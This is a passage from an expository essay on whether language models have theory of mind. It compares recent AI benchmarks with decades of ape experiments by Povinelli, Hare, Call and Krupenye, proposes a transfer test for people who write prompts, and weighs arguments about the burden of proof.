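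Finding the information in a model's internal activity doesn't show that the model uses it. The two kinds of story also differ in wording, so a system that detected only whether somebody left the room could have internal activity that separates them. Riemer and colleagues likewise point out that a model can predict an agent perfectly by relying on something that merely always accompanies what the agent is thinking about. A more convincing experiment would be to change the internal activity and check whether the model's prediction about the character changes to match, while its answers about the object's actual location stay the same.

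### Agents that have to act

The newest tests require models to influence other agents' beliefs. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026), the model has to make Sally look in the wrong place, rather than predict where she will look as in the original story. It does this by sending characters in and out of rooms and moving objects. Harder goals involve making one person believe something about what another believes.

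GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of these tasks and was the only one of six models to beat a group of 40 people recruited online. On the tasks that involved false beliefs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 81% when it only had to answer questions about a finished story, but 48% when it had to create the false beliefs. GPT-5 did about equally well on both, passing 77% and 80% respectively. However, its success rate varied more than people's did between settings such as a hotel and a military base, although the setting made no difference to the logic.

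Slater and colleagues don't rule out shortcuts. The characters did whatever the model told them and formed their beliefs by fixed rules, so a system could succeed by keeping a record of who was in which room when each thing moved. A system that used this record to give someone a false belief might already count as representing beliefs, depending on how demanding the definition is.

Their tasks came from ExploreToM, a program that generates stories about beliefs and can search for the hardest ones. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, GPT-4o did only slightly better than chance on ExploreToM's hardest stories, but training models on stories of this kind raised accuracy by around 27 points. Ullman had foreseen that once a generator of test items exists, developers can train on its output, and a high score is then weaker evidence of what a model has learned.

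Language models still do poorly when they work with partners who have information of their own. In Juneja, Lu and colleagues' *EnactToM* (2026), two or more agents share a simulated house. Each has private information, can enter only some rooms and can send only a few messages. The researchers first confirmed that agents could complete every task when every agent had all the information. On the harder half of the benchmark, none of seven models, including GPT-5.4, completed any task three times out of three, though they correctly answered an average of 45% of the questions about what their partners knew.

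The zero is partly due to how the tasks were made. A program generated them from examples, and for the harder half, 90% of the examples were tasks that leading models had already failed. For the standard half, the figure was 80%. The two most successful models on that half were Google's Gemini Flash, which succeeded in 42.5% of its attempts, and Gemini Pro, which succeeded in 39.2%. Both answered only 27.5% of the questions about beliefs correctly. Juneja and colleagues conclude that models can report what their partners know but can't act on it reliably. That fits the results on the harder half, but on the standard half, the two Gemini models succeeded at the tasks more often than they answered the belief questions correctly.

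A failure here is also ambiguous, because agents might fail to represent what their partners know, or they might lose track of a long plan with too few messages to spare. The researchers read 40 failures and attributed 37 to poor handling of who knew what. One agent opened a fridge as required but never told the teammates who needed to know. Another told its partners which cabinet to use only after they had used up their messages and put the object on the wrong one. The best public models in late 2026 are newer than any in these experiments, so some of these failures may also have disappeared. The charity worker who typed "as we agreed" made the same mistake of having the decisive information and not passing it on.

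## Research on theory of mind in apes, and how far it carries over

Psychologists have argued since 1978 about whether apes understand other minds or have only learned which cues to follow. The dispute over language models repeats much of this argument, including the suspicion that good scores may come from shortcuts. Ape researchers have had longer to look for ways to rule shortcuts out.

### Sarah and the bananas

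Premack and Woodruff studied Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee with ten years' experience of laboratory tests. They showed her four half-minute videotapes of a man in a cage trying to get bananas that were out of reach, for example because they hung from the ceiling. A trainer paused each tape near the end, gave Sarah two photographs and left the room so that he could not give away the answer. One photograph showed a solution, such as the man stepping onto a box. Sarah chose correctly in 21 of 24 trials. All three mistakes were on the problem in which the man had to take cement blocks out of a box before he could move it.

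She also solved problems that did not involve food. In one, a tape showed someone shivering beside a heater that had gone out, and she had to choose a burning paper wick over an unlit one and a burnt-out one. She made one mistake in twelve choices of this kind.

Premack and Woodruff argued that Sarah understood what the man was trying to do. They also considered that she might just be completing familiar sequences, since she had often watched her trainers light the heater. According to Kaminski, Call and Tomasello (2008), another team published data from its own chimpanzees in the same year as Premack and Woodruff's paper, suggesting that simple association was enough to solve such tasks.

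Sarah might also have chosen whatever she would have done herself. To test this, Premack and Woodruff filmed the banana problems again, replacing Keith, her favourite trainer, with a man they call Bill, for whom she showed no affection. This time she could choose between a solution and a bad outcome, such as the man falling over the box. She chose the solution eight times out of eight for Keith and twice out of eight for Bill, so she was not just picking what she would do. But she may have been choosing what she wanted to happen rather than predicting what the man would do. If so, she could have got her original 21 right answers by wanting Keith to have his bananas. She would still have had to understand what he wanted, but not what he knew or believed.

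Dennett replied to the study in *Beliefs about beliefs* (1978), where he proposed testing for an understanding of false beliefs. His example was the Punch and Judy puppet show. Small children squeal with delight as Punch prepares to throw a box over a cliff, because they know he wrongly thinks Judy is still inside. Child psychologists turned the idea into stories that end with a question, but apes cannot follow such stories. According to Neurodiving's *An Intellectualist Fossil*, the psychologists ignored Dennett's other suggestion, which was to watch for spontaneous behaviour such as laughter. The best-known evidence that apes understand false beliefs eventually came from a spontaneous behaviour, where the apes looked.

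### A person with a bucket on their head

Povinelli and Eddy (1996), in *What Young Chimpanzees Know about Seeing*, asked the more basic question of whether chimpanzees understand seeing at all. They ran 15 studies with preschool children and six or seven young chimpanzees. Povinelli (2001), in *The Minds of Humans and Apes Are Different Outcomes*, describes the main ones.

The chimpanzees had learned to beg for fruit by reaching through a hole in a transparent panel. When only one person was behind the panel, they used the hole in front of that person 98% of the time. The researchers then tested them with two people, only one of whom could see the ape. When the other had a bucket over her head, a blindfold, or her hands over her eyes, the chimpanzees begged from both people equally often. They favored the person who could see them only when the other had turned her back. Yet these chimpanzees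 knew from experience that a bucket blocks sight, because they liked to put buckets over their own heads and walk around until they bumped into something.

Povinelli suspected that the training had taught the chimpanzees to beg from anyone whose body faced forward. So he had both people turn their backs, with one looking over her shoulder at the ape, and the chimpanzees chose between them at random.

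After further practice, with people holding screens in front of their faces, the chimpanzees learned to choose the person who could see them. They then also passed the over-the-shoulder test. They may have understood that the task was about seeing, or learned to choose a visible face. To find out which, the researchers blindfolded one person across the eyes and the other across the mouth, leaving the same amount of each face showing. The chimpanzees again chose at random.

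The same animals did follow people's gaze. When a person looked at something on the far side of a partition, the chimpanzees looked around it, as if they understood that nobody can see through it. Povinelli and Eddy left open the possibilities that older chimpanzees would do better, that chimpanzees judge attention by signs other than the eyes, or that only humans understand seeing as something mental.

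### Competing for food

Another explanation is that the setting didn't suit chimpanzees, who compete for food and may not expect anyone to hand it over. Hare, Call and colleagues tried competition instead in *Chimpanzees know what conspecifics do and do not see* (2000), where "conspecifics" means members of the same species. They put a dominant chimpanzee and a subordinate one on opposite sides of a room containing two pieces of food. The dominant would take any food it could see, but a barrier hid one piece from it. The subordinates went for the hidden piece more often than the visible one. They did this even when they had a head start, so they could not simply react to the dominant's movements. Call (2001) reports that the preference disappeared when the barrier was transparent.

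Hare, Call and Tomasello (2001, *Do chimpanzees know what conspecifics know?*) then tested whether subordinates keep track of what a dominant has seen earlier. Chimpanzees had mostly failed previous experiments in which they had to ask for food from a person who had watched someone hide it. Here, a human hid one piece of food on the subordinate's side of one of two barriers. The dominant either watched, had its door closed throughout, or watched and then had its door closed while the human moved the food. The subordinate saw everything, including whether the dominant was watching. The dominant's door was always closed when the subordinate made its choice.

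Nine subordinates took part. They got more food when the dominant had not seen where it was hidden, or had seen it hidden somewhere else. In each comparison, eight of the nine did better in the predicted condition, and the other did equally well in both. Fear of a dominant that had stared at the food can't easily explain this, because the misinformed dominants had also watched the human hide it. In a second experiment, the researchers sometimes replaced the dominant that had watched with one that had not. Subordinates got more food after a replacement, so they apparently kept track of which individual had seen what.

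In the third experiment, the human hid two pieces of food and the dominant saw only one of them, but the subordinates showed no preference for the other piece. Hare and colleagues think this setup changed the nature of the competition. They may be right, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the result, and this experiment offered the most direct choice between food the dominant had seen and food it had not.

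Attempts to repeat the 2000 study gave mixed results. *Do Chimpanzees Know What Each Other See?* reports eight experiments in which subordinates again ended up with more hidden food than visible food, but did not consistently choose the hidden food. Without that preference, getting more hidden food is weak evidence that subordinates know what dominants see, since dominants eat most of the visible food. Braeuer, Call and Tomasello found the preference again in *Chimpanzees really know what others can see in a competitive situation*, but it depended on the space in which the animals competed. Call and Tomasello (2008) concluded that chimpanzees understand others' goals, perceptions and knowledge, but that nobody had shown they understand false beliefs.

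### The logical problem

Povinelli, by contrast, argued with Jennifer Vonk, and later with Derek Penn, that experiments like these could not show that chimpanzees understand what others see or know. A chimpanzee can't observe another's mental state, so it has to infer it from something it can observe, such as a dominant chimpanzee facing the food while a human hides it. But it could also respond to that cue directly, without inferring a mental state.

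Let c stand for the observable cues, m(c) for the mental state that a mind-reader infers from them, and g for the mind-reader's rule about what someone in that state will do. The mind-reader's prediction is

f(c) = g(m(c))

A behaviour-reader could learn f in one step, as the rule "a dominant that was facing the food when it disappeared will go and get it", and would then make exactly the same predictions. In *Chimpanzee minds*, Povinelli and Vonk call general rules like this "behavioural abstractions" and assume that chimpanzees form them. Their "reinterpretation hypothesis" is that the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees already had this ability, and humans later evolved a second system that describes the same behaviour in terms of mental states.

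In the 1990s, the psychologist Andrew Whiten suggested that we could detect mind-reading from how much an animal has to learn. Suppose ten cues indicate that a rival knows about some food, and a rival that knows might do any of ten things. An animal that learns every link separately needs 100 rules, while one that has the idea "it knows about the food" needs only 20, ten from the cues to the idea and ten from the idea to the actions. If the animal learns an eleventh cue and immediately makes all ten predictions from it, it probably has something that links the cues to the predictions. But the idea "it has had a clear line to the food" would provide that link just as well as "it knows".

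Heyes (1998), in *Theory of mind in nonhuman primates*, also found the evidence unconvincing, but proposed an experiment to get round the problem, now known as the goggles test. An ape first finds out whether it can see through a new pair of goggles, then watches somebody else wear them. It has never seen how anyone behaves in such goggles, so it has no rule about them to apply. If it still correctly predicts the wearer's behaviour, it must be using its own experience of seeing.

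### King Kong and the two haystacks

Apes appeared to pass an ordinary false-belief test before researchers gave them one that included the goggles test. In *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs*, Krupenye, Kano and colleagues (2016) showed short videos to 41 chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans and tracked their eyes. In the first video, a person in a King Kong suit hits a man and hides in one of two haystacks while the man watches. The man goes to fetch a stick, and King Kong runs away. The man then returns and walks down the middle. The researchers recorded which haystack the ape looked at first. In the second video, King Kong steals a stone and hides it in one of two boxes.

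Both haystacks were empty by the time the man came back, so an ape could not succeed by looking at King Kong's real location. In one version of each video, King Kong (or the stone) changed places before the man left, and in the other, after he left. An ape that always looked at the last hiding place would be right in only one version.

In the first video, 20 apes looked first at the haystack where the man should have believed King Kong was, 10 looked first at the other haystack, and 10 looked at neither. A split that uneven would occur by chance about 10% of the time. In the second video, the split was 17 to 5, which would occur by chance about 2% of the time. Over both videos, the apes got 18 of 24 first looks right in one version and 19 of 28 in the other. When the researchers showed the first video to the same apes again, the split was 19 to 12, which could easily be chance, though the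 combined result of the two rounds was statistically significant. The evidence is real but modest, and much of it comes from the second video.

Buttelmann, Buttelmann and colleagues (2017) found supporting evidence with a different method, giving apes the chance to help a person whose belief was either true or false (*Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task*).

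Heyes replied to the eye-tracking study that general effects of attention and memory might have guided the apes' eyes, even if they did not understand the man as an agent. Krupenye, Kano and colleagues tested this in *A test of the submentalizing hypothesis* (2017) by replacing the characters with inanimate shapes. The apes no longer showed a significant preference for the correct side. But they also made far fewer anticipatory looks, which left less data in which a preference could appear.

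Even if Heyes was wrong about this, the apes might have followed the rule that people look for things where they last saw them. That rule gives the right answer in every version of both videos.

### A barrier that some apes had looked through

Kano, Krupenye and colleagues (2019), in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action*, combined the false-belief video with Heyes's goggles test. They made two barriers of white cloth that looked identical from a distance. Up close, an ape could see through one, but the other was opaque. Each of 47 apes spent a few minutes with one barrier while an experimenter moved food and toys behind it. All the apes then watched the same video, in which the man hid behind the barrier while King Kong moved the stone and took it away. Apes that had found the barrier opaque should have expected the man to look in the original box, while those that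 had seen through it should have had no particular expectation.

The researchers measured looking with the score

(time on the original box − time on the other box) / (total time on both)

An ape that looked at the original box for two seconds and the other for half a second would score 0.6. Only 30 apes looked at either box. Those that had experienced the opaque barrier scored higher, and a difference this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time. The apes' first looks showed no effect. In the opaque group, seven looked first at the original box and six at the other.

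Heyes had earlier criticised a similar experiment with infants, in which some wore an opaque blindfold and others wore a see-through one. Infants used to the see-through kind might have found the actor's blindfold less distracting, and so noticed more of what happened to the object. They might also have recognised the cloth from home, or picked up differences in how the experimenters behaved. Kano and colleagues checked that both groups of apes had watched the barrier and the stone for similar amounts of time. They also chose cloth the apes didn't usually see, and had the same experimenters make the same movements for both groups.

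These are good answers, but the result is fragile. It appeared in only one of two measures, and in fewer than two thirds of the apes. Kano and colleagues had also started with black barriers, which caused problems (one chimpanzee was afraid of them), and analysed only the data from the white ones. Attempts to replicate the human experiments that inspired this design have often failed for the version used here, in which the object moves after the person has stopped watching. Other species may not pass. *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* reports a negative result.

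The test also leaves a narrower form of the logical problem unsolved. The apes might have learned that the cloth blocks the line between a pair of eyes and an object, then applied an existing rule about people whose line of sight is blocked. Kano and colleagues accept that they can't exclude this. The psychologist Ian Apperly and the philosopher Stephen Butterfill offer another possibility, that apes track where someone last encountered an object without representing a belief about it. Such a system should fail when the false belief is about what something is, as when a man sees the red side of a toy, later sees its blue side, and thinks there are two toys.

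Povinelli and Henley (2020) object to tests of this kind in general. The task has to be familiar enough for the animal to make sense of, but new enough that the animal's old rules don't apply, and they argue that researchers have no principled way to find the point between the two. Povinelli once hoped that experiments could reveal higher-order thinking in animals, but now says this optimism "requires considerable dampening".

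### Bonobos that point

In most of these experiments, the ape had to anticipate what somebody else would do. *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners* (Townrow and Krupenye, 2025) tested whether apes supply information that somebody else lacks, which is closer to writing a prompt. According to SciTechDaily, the subjects were three male bonobos named Nyota, Kanzi and Teco. Each sat across a table from Townrow while a second person put a grape or a Cheerio under one of three cups. Townrow could see the hiding place in some trials but not in others, and the bonobo got the treat if Townrow found it.

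Townrow then asked where the treat was and waited ten seconds. The bonobos pointed more often and more quickly when he had not seen which cup the treat was under, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *When Bonobos Know What You Don't, They'll Tell You*. The primatologist Catherine Crockford told Michigan Public (2025) that at least two of the three showed the effect and she would like to see the study repeated with more animals.

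In *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes*, Tauzin cites other experiments with much larger samples, whose subjects had no relevant previous experience, and concludes that the ability may be specific to humans. Previous experience matters because pointing was useful mainly when Townrow hadn't seen the treat, so an animal that had spent years with people could have learned to point whenever something blocked the other person's view. Critics have also asked whether a bonobo would expect an ignorant partner to search, or be surprised if the partner picked the right cup out of fifty on the first try. A learned rule about when to point would not produce either reaction.

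### What carries over to language models

Researchers can apply much of this to language models and to the people who use them, but some of the evidence means something different in each case:

| | Apes | Language models | People writing prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing surface cues | Blindfold over the eyes or the mouth | Clear or opaque container | Fact the model has or lacks |
| Transfer to something new | Cloth the apes had never seen | Story that nothing in training resembles | Unfamiliar software feature |
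| Revealing mistake | Choosing a visible face when it cannot see | Expecting a false belief when the character can see | Repeating what the model already has |
| Learning during the test | Few trials | Fresh conversation each time | No feedback until the end |
| Internal workings | Very hard to study | Open to inspection and change | Visible only coarsely |
| Ancestry shared with humans | Yes | No | Human |

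Povinelli's begging experiments carry over best. He worked out which simple rule could explain each success, then found a case where that rule and an understanding of seeing would lead to different choices. Ullman did the same for language models by altering the popcorn story. The mistakes show which rule the subject was using. In one experiment by Sanjida O'Connell and Robin Dunbar, four chimpanzees passed the false-belief trials but failed the true-belief controls, so their success is no more convincing than o1-preview's on the reworded Sally stories.

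Failures can also be misleading. Chimpanzees seemed to know nothing about seeing when they begged from people, but they did better when they competed for food. GPT-4 scored low on the faux pas test because its answers were too cautious. Researchers who want to show that a model lacks theory of mind should therefore test it on several kinds of task, including ones that resemble how people use it.

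Transfer of learning is much harder to test in language models than in apes. Kano and colleagues could be fairly confident that no ape had seen anyone behind their barriers. A language model's training data probably includes hundreds of versions of the Sally and Anne story, along with papers explaining the right answer. Even when a story is new, the model may be applying a general rule for such stories.

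Models have a practical advantage over apes as subjects. Povinelli usually gave each ape only four test trials per experiment, to limit what it could learn from them. A model with its memory off starts every conversation in the same state, so researchers can run thousands of trials without it learning from earlier ones. But all the trials of one model still test a single subject, as Sarah's trials did.

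Researchers can also look inside a model for m, the step between cues and predictions that a behaviour-reader doesn't need. Suppose ten different ways of describing a character as ignorant all produced the same pattern of activity, and changing that pattern changed the model's predictions about what the character would say, fetch and search for. Separate links between cues and actions could not explain that result. Nobody can run this test on a bonobo. The result would not fully answer Povinelli's objection, because the pattern might represent a blocked line of sight. Researchers could test for that with stories in which a character is ignorant for some other reason, such as being unable to read a label.

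The argument that apes have minds like ours because we share ancestors does not carry over to language models, whose behaviour resembles ours because they were trained on what people wrote. Povinelli traces the argument to David Hume, Charles Darwin and George Romanes, who inferred similar minds from similar behaviour. Humans and chimpanzees inherited much of their behaviour from the same ancestors, so it is reasonable to suspect that similar processes produce it. Someone who rejects Morgan's canon, the rule that favours the psychologically simplest explanation of an animal's behaviour, can appeal to this shared history instead. Povinelli thinks the inference is weak even for apes, since three-year-olds and five-year-olds behave alike in many ways but understand minds differently.

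### A transfer test for people who write prompts

The logical problem also applies to people. A user who adds context to a prompt may be representing what the model doesn't know. Or the user may have learned that longer prompts get better answers, as the people using DALL-E 3 perhaps did. *On Deflationary Accounts of Human Action Understanding* discusses whether clever behaviour-reading could explain much of how people understand each other.

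Unlike apes, people can be asked why they added something to a prompt. But if the reinterpretation hypothesis is right, people readily describe in mental terms behaviour that an older system has already produced. A user who says "I realised it didn't know about the trustees" may be reporting how they decided, or may be explaining a habit afterwards.

Watching people open a new chat would not settle the matter either. Many have learned to paste everything in again when the window is empty, and an empty window is a cue like a visible face. A better test would adapt the goggles experiment, with a feature whose effects nobody had seen before:

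1. Participants use a messaging program with a side panel of notes. They start at the receiving end, answering requests from other people. For half of them, the sender's notes appear on the receiver's screen. For the other half, the panel is blank.
2. They then become senders, and a chatbot takes over the receiver's place, with the same screen they had. The sender's panel looks identical in both groups.
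3. Each sender has ten facts relevant to a task, five in the notes and five on a sheet of paper. The facts are equally important, and the researchers vary which ones go where.
4. The request has room for only five facts. Senders see no replies until they have finished.

Participants who had seen the notes as receivers should use most of their space for the facts on paper. Those who had seen a blank panel should realise that the chatbot lacks all ten facts, and so choose about equally from both sources. If, for illustration, the first group took 80% of its facts from the paper and the second took 50%, the difference would be 30 percentage points. People who had learned only that longer prompts work would fill the available space in both groups, and their choice of facts would not differ between the groups. The same goes for people who always state the audience, length and purpose.

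A difference would show that people track what information the chatbot has, but they could do that with only a system model. A second task would have to give the chatbot all the information it needs and still leave room for it to misread the request. For example, the chatbot might have both Tuesday's conversation about how to shorten the report and a list headed "Actions agreed by the steering group". For a comparison group, the list would have a different heading. Someone who checked only whether the chatbot had the agreed terms would write "Shorten the report as we agreed" in both cases. Someone who considered how a reader would interpret that request would be more likely to reword it when the list had the steering group heading.

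Povinelli and Henley could reply that people may also have a rule for this, such as naming the document whenever a phrase could refer to two. The researchers could make that explanation less likely by asking participants to write down, before sending anything, what the chatbot would do with the short version. Someone following only the naming rule would know to change the wording, but not that the chatbot might build the summary around the steering group's actions.

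## Who bears the burden of proof about theory of mind in AI

Povinelli could always suggest another rule that an ape might be following, and a sceptic can do the same for a language model. How much such a suggestion counts depends on who has to produce the evidence. If people who credit a model with theory of mind must rule out every alternative, one untested rule is enough to block their claim, but it counts for very little if sceptics must show that the model follows it.

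### Three kinds of default

A burden of proof determines which side must produce evidence and which view stands until that side does. In a criminal trial, the prosecution carries the burden. A juror may have to acquit a defendant they think is probably guilty, so the view that stands by default isn't necessarily the more likely one.

The burden of proof about theory of mind in AI rests on a prior probability, which is how likely someone thinks a claim is before seeing a particular piece of evidence. That evidence should then raise or lower the probability.

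A null hypothesis is a precise claim, usually that there is no effect or no difference. Researchers try to reject it by showing that their data would be very surprising if it were true. For Kosinski's false-belief tasks, one null hypothesis is that the model guesses. GPT-4 passed 75% of tasks that a guesser would almost never pass, so we can reject that hypothesis. This doesn't establish theory of mind, because a system that had learned word patterns would also beat a guesser. Failing to reject the null hypothesis would not have shown that GPT-4 lacked theory of mind either. *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* compares this to seeing only white swans, which doesn't prove that there are no black ones.

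A null hypothesis, a low prior and a burden of proof are easy to confuse. Ullman writes that the "zero-hypothesis" for testing models should be sceptical, which sounds like a null hypothesis. He later says that we should start by "presuming strongly" that models have not developed theory of mind, which sounds more like a low prior or a burden of proof. Researchers may choose a null hypothesis because it is easy to test, but anyone who starts with a low prior needs a reason to think it unlikely that models have theory of mind. The philosopher Kristin Andrews has objected to a similar confusion in animal research, where "the animal lacks the capacity" is a common null hypothesis.

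### Presuming that models have no theory of mind

Ullman does give reasons for his presumption. They go roughly like this:

1. People readily see minds where there are none, for example in the wind.
2. The impression that a language model understands other minds is therefore poor evidence that it does.
3. A model could learn so many examples that it answers most new ones correctly without any general grasp of beliefs.
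4. We should therefore presume that it has no theory of mind until it does something that this kind of learning can't easily explain.

ELIZA, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, is the usual illustration of the first premise. It mostly turned people's statements into questions, yet some users felt it understood them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* cites the view that people see minds in machines because they interpret them using abilities that helped their ancestors deal with other people and animals.

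People's tendency to see minds in things is a good reason to distrust a user's impression of a chatbot, but a weaker reason to distrust a test. A computer can check whether a model answered "popcorn" or "chocolate", so the bias can only affect how researchers design the test and interpret the score. Ullman's argument therefore depends mostly on his third premise.

Sceptics can also appeal to Morgan's canon, the principle of preferring lower mental faculties to higher ones when explaining behaviour. Pang and colleagues apply it to Kosinski's results, proposing associative learning as the lower explanation. Even a simple electronic circuit can learn by association. Language models learn from text and feedback produced by people who have theory of mind, so they might reproduce the right answers by recognising patterns. Pang and colleagues admit that the canon "may lack justification", but think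 that overlooking association is also a mistake. They want researchers to rule out simpler explanations and gather several kinds of evidence before crediting models with theory of mind.

They also say that a model that predicts false beliefs too often, even when the container is transparent, may have been trained specifically to pass these tests. The reasoning models that de Haan and colleagues tested in 2026 made this mistake in most stories about moved objects, but rarely in stories about labels.

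It isn't obvious which explanation is "lower" for a language model, since the same network would produce the answers either way. In a March 2023 version of the paper, Kosinski called the pattern explanation "quite extraordinary", because it implies that the psychologists who wrote the tests never noticed regularities in language that give away the answers. This seems less extraordinary now, because Ullman found a regularity of this kind. Having a character read the label at the end of the story strongly affected GPT-3.5's answers, even if she had written the misleading label herself.

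Other sceptics appeal to how the models are built. *Noosemia* (2025) argues that language models convincingly simulate theory of mind but lack the cognitive architecture that produces it in humans. It also cites their failures on altered tests. But if lacking that architecture is enough to rule out theory of mind, test results are irrelevant, whether the models pass or fail. *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (2022) calls this position "axiomatic rejection". Someone who holds it is not really assigning a burden of proof, because no test result could meet that burden. Ullman doesn't hold this position, since he believes that computers could in principle have any human mental ability, including theory of mind.

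### The same test for people and machines

The opposing argument is that a test that counts for humans should count for machines. Ullman presents it as a dilemma from Kosinski. Either the standard tests are valid and models that pass them have theory of mind, or those models don't have it and psychologists must re-examine the tests and perhaps scrap them. According to Ullman, Kosinski accepts the first option.

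Kosinski's own wording is more cautious. In the March 2023 version, he offers theory of mind as one "potential explanation" and unknown language patterns as another. He asks how, if the second is right, we can be sure that humans don't pass the tests in the same way. In the final version, he says that scepticism is justified and leaves readers to decide whether current models have theory of mind.

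Kosinski has a good reply to anyone who thinks that a system made of simple parts can't have theory of mind. He builds on a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, who imagined an English speaker in a room answering messages in Chinese by following instructions, and argued that this person understands no Chinese. Kosinski imagines replacing every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain with a tiny room of this kind. None of the people in the rooms understands Chinese, but he argues that the whole replica does, and that it also has theory of mind. Since a single room has neither, theory of mind must appear somewhere between one room and the full replica. The argument doesn't show where a language model falls between the two.

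The parity argument needs three premises: passing the test is evidence of theory of mind in people, some models pass it, and nothing else we know about people and models makes a pass weaker evidence for one than for the other. Ullman rejects the third. It is rude to ignore a person who wishes us a nice day, but not a recording triggered by a motion detector, because we know what produced the words in each case. Similarly, we know that a child who passes the Sally test has had far less language to learn from than a model has. The test can therefore be good evidence about children and weak evidence about models, and psychologists can keep using it.

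Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, defend a broader kind of parity. They begin with an example from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad. If we had written to a pen-pal all our lives, we would take it for granted that they had a mind, even though we had never seen them. It would be arbitrary to stop believing this just because the pen-pal turned out to be a machine. Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that we should attribute mental states to anything that seems to have them, unless we find a good reason not to. They limit this to states such as beliefs and desires, and are much more cautious about consciousness.

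They put the burden of proof on those who say that a model's training rules out a mind. Saying that a model is trained to predict the next word does not meet that burden. A model may have to learn some logic to continue "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is". This description of its training is also true whether the model matches superficial patterns or has a general theory of mind, so it can't help us choose between them. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, likewise argue that people who call models "just next-token predictors" need to justify the "just".

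A pen pal's lifetime of sensible letters is good evidence of a mind because, until recently, nothing without a mind could write them. But training on a vast number of other people's letters might be another way to produce them. Grzankowski and colleagues accept this reasoning about consciousness, where learning from many descriptions of experience could explain why models describe experiences without having any. Models also learn from many stories about false beliefs, but Kosinski replies that this is how he would expect a model to acquire theory of mind, and that children seem to learn it partly from stories too. This training is compatible with a model having theory of mind or lacking it, so it's hard to see how it could justify either default.

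### Excuses for people and for machines

A related complaint is that sceptics judge machines more harshly than people. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, base their version of it on the distinction between competence and performance. As the psychologist Chaz Firestone explains it, competence is the knowledge behind an ability, and performance is what we observe. A student who cheats performs well without competence, and a very nervous student may perform badly despite having it. Psychologists allow for both possibilities when they study people. Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers studying language models mostly allow only for the first, so they look for other explanations when a model succeeds but treat its failures as a lack of competence. They suspect this comes from a reasonable wish to avoid anthropomorphism, but agree with the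 philosopher Cameron Buckner that one bias can't be corrected by adopting another.

One study found that people were better than language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in complicated sentences. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. When the researcher Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better. In another study, models often did worse when asked which of two sentences was better English ("Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied") than when researchers compared the probabilities the models gave to the two sentences. Asking the models directly could therefore underestimate their grammatical ability.

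Millière and Rathkopf also object to dismissing a model's success because the model works differently from a person. A model that has learned a general method of addition can add, even if no human uses that method. They accept that human abilities are the natural place to start, since we know those, but say we shouldn't turn every human feature into a requirement.

If every failure has an excuse, no result can count against a model. An excuse should therefore come with a prediction that the model will succeed once the obstacle is gone. Strachan and colleagues confirmed one such prediction when they reworded the faux pas question and GPT-4 got every item right. Kosinski's excuse for GPT-3.5 looks weaker. He suggests that it may have failed the transparent-bag story because it didn't understand transparency, much as poor children once failed an item on an intelligence test because they didn't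 know what a regatta was. But Ullman's story also said that "you can see what is inside", so it did not rely on the word "transparent".

### Letting the evidence decide

Millière and Rathkopf quote the philosopher Elliott Sober, who wrote about similar biases in animal research that "the only prophylactic we need is empiricism". On this view, attributing too much to a creature and attributing too little are both mistakes, and a rule that always prefers one mistake to the other is no substitute for investigating. Each side therefore bears the burden of proof for its own claims.

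An advantage of this approach is that it can give different answers for different claims. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* attributes much of the disagreement to two meanings of "having" theory of mind. It can mean that a model reaches the same conclusions as people about what others believe, or that it also reaches them by the same kind of computation. Good test scores directly support the first claim but are only indirect evidence for the second.

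*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) warns against an "ascription fallacy", which is inferring human-like cognition from an AI system's performance. Its example is Centaur, a language model that researchers fine-tuned on more than ten million decisions from psychology experiments. Some people have proposed models like Centaur as models of human thinking. But other language models without that training matched human behaviour about as well when given only information about how each task worked.

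In October 2026, the review *Agentic Large Language Models* reported that models match people on static tests of theory of mind, but that evidence that they do so in the same way is limited. Models do represent beliefs separately from reality, and these representations can help cause their answers, which is more than any ape experiment has shown. But the link between what models represent and what they plan to do is fragile. The review adds that psychologists still disagree about how theory of mind works in humans, so it is hard to say what a model would have to match.

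Evidence can only change an opinion that somebody already has, so it is not enough on its own. Two people who agree on every test result can still disagree about theory of mind in AI if they started with different opinions.

### How far one test should move a sceptic

Bayes' rule shows how much the starting point matters. Let p be someone's prior probability that a system has theory of mind. Suppose that a system with theory of mind passes a certain test 90% of the time, and one without it passes with probability f. After a pass, the probability that the system has theory of mind is

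P(theory of mind | pass) = 0.9p / [0.9p + f(1 − p)]

Take a sceptic with a prior of 0.1 and an undecided person with a prior of 0.5. (All these figures are illustrative.)

| Prior | After passing an easy test (f = 0.6) | After passing a hard test (f = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

The easy test hardly changes either person's opinion, which still depends mostly on where they started. The hard test moves both a long way, though they still disagree. If the system then passes a second, independent hard test, the sceptic's probability rises to 0.90 and the undecided person's to 0.99. The system would have to pass eleven easy tests to bring the sceptic to 0.90. The choice of default therefore matters most when the evidence is weak, and a few hard, independent tests can make it almost irrelevant.

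The tests have to be independent, and tests of theory of mind often aren't. Across the eleven models Kosinski tested, scores on stories about labels and stories about moved objects correlated at 0.98. Kosinski takes this as a sign that the tests measure one ability reliably. It also means that a model's score on one kind of story predicts its score on the other, so the second result adds little evidence.

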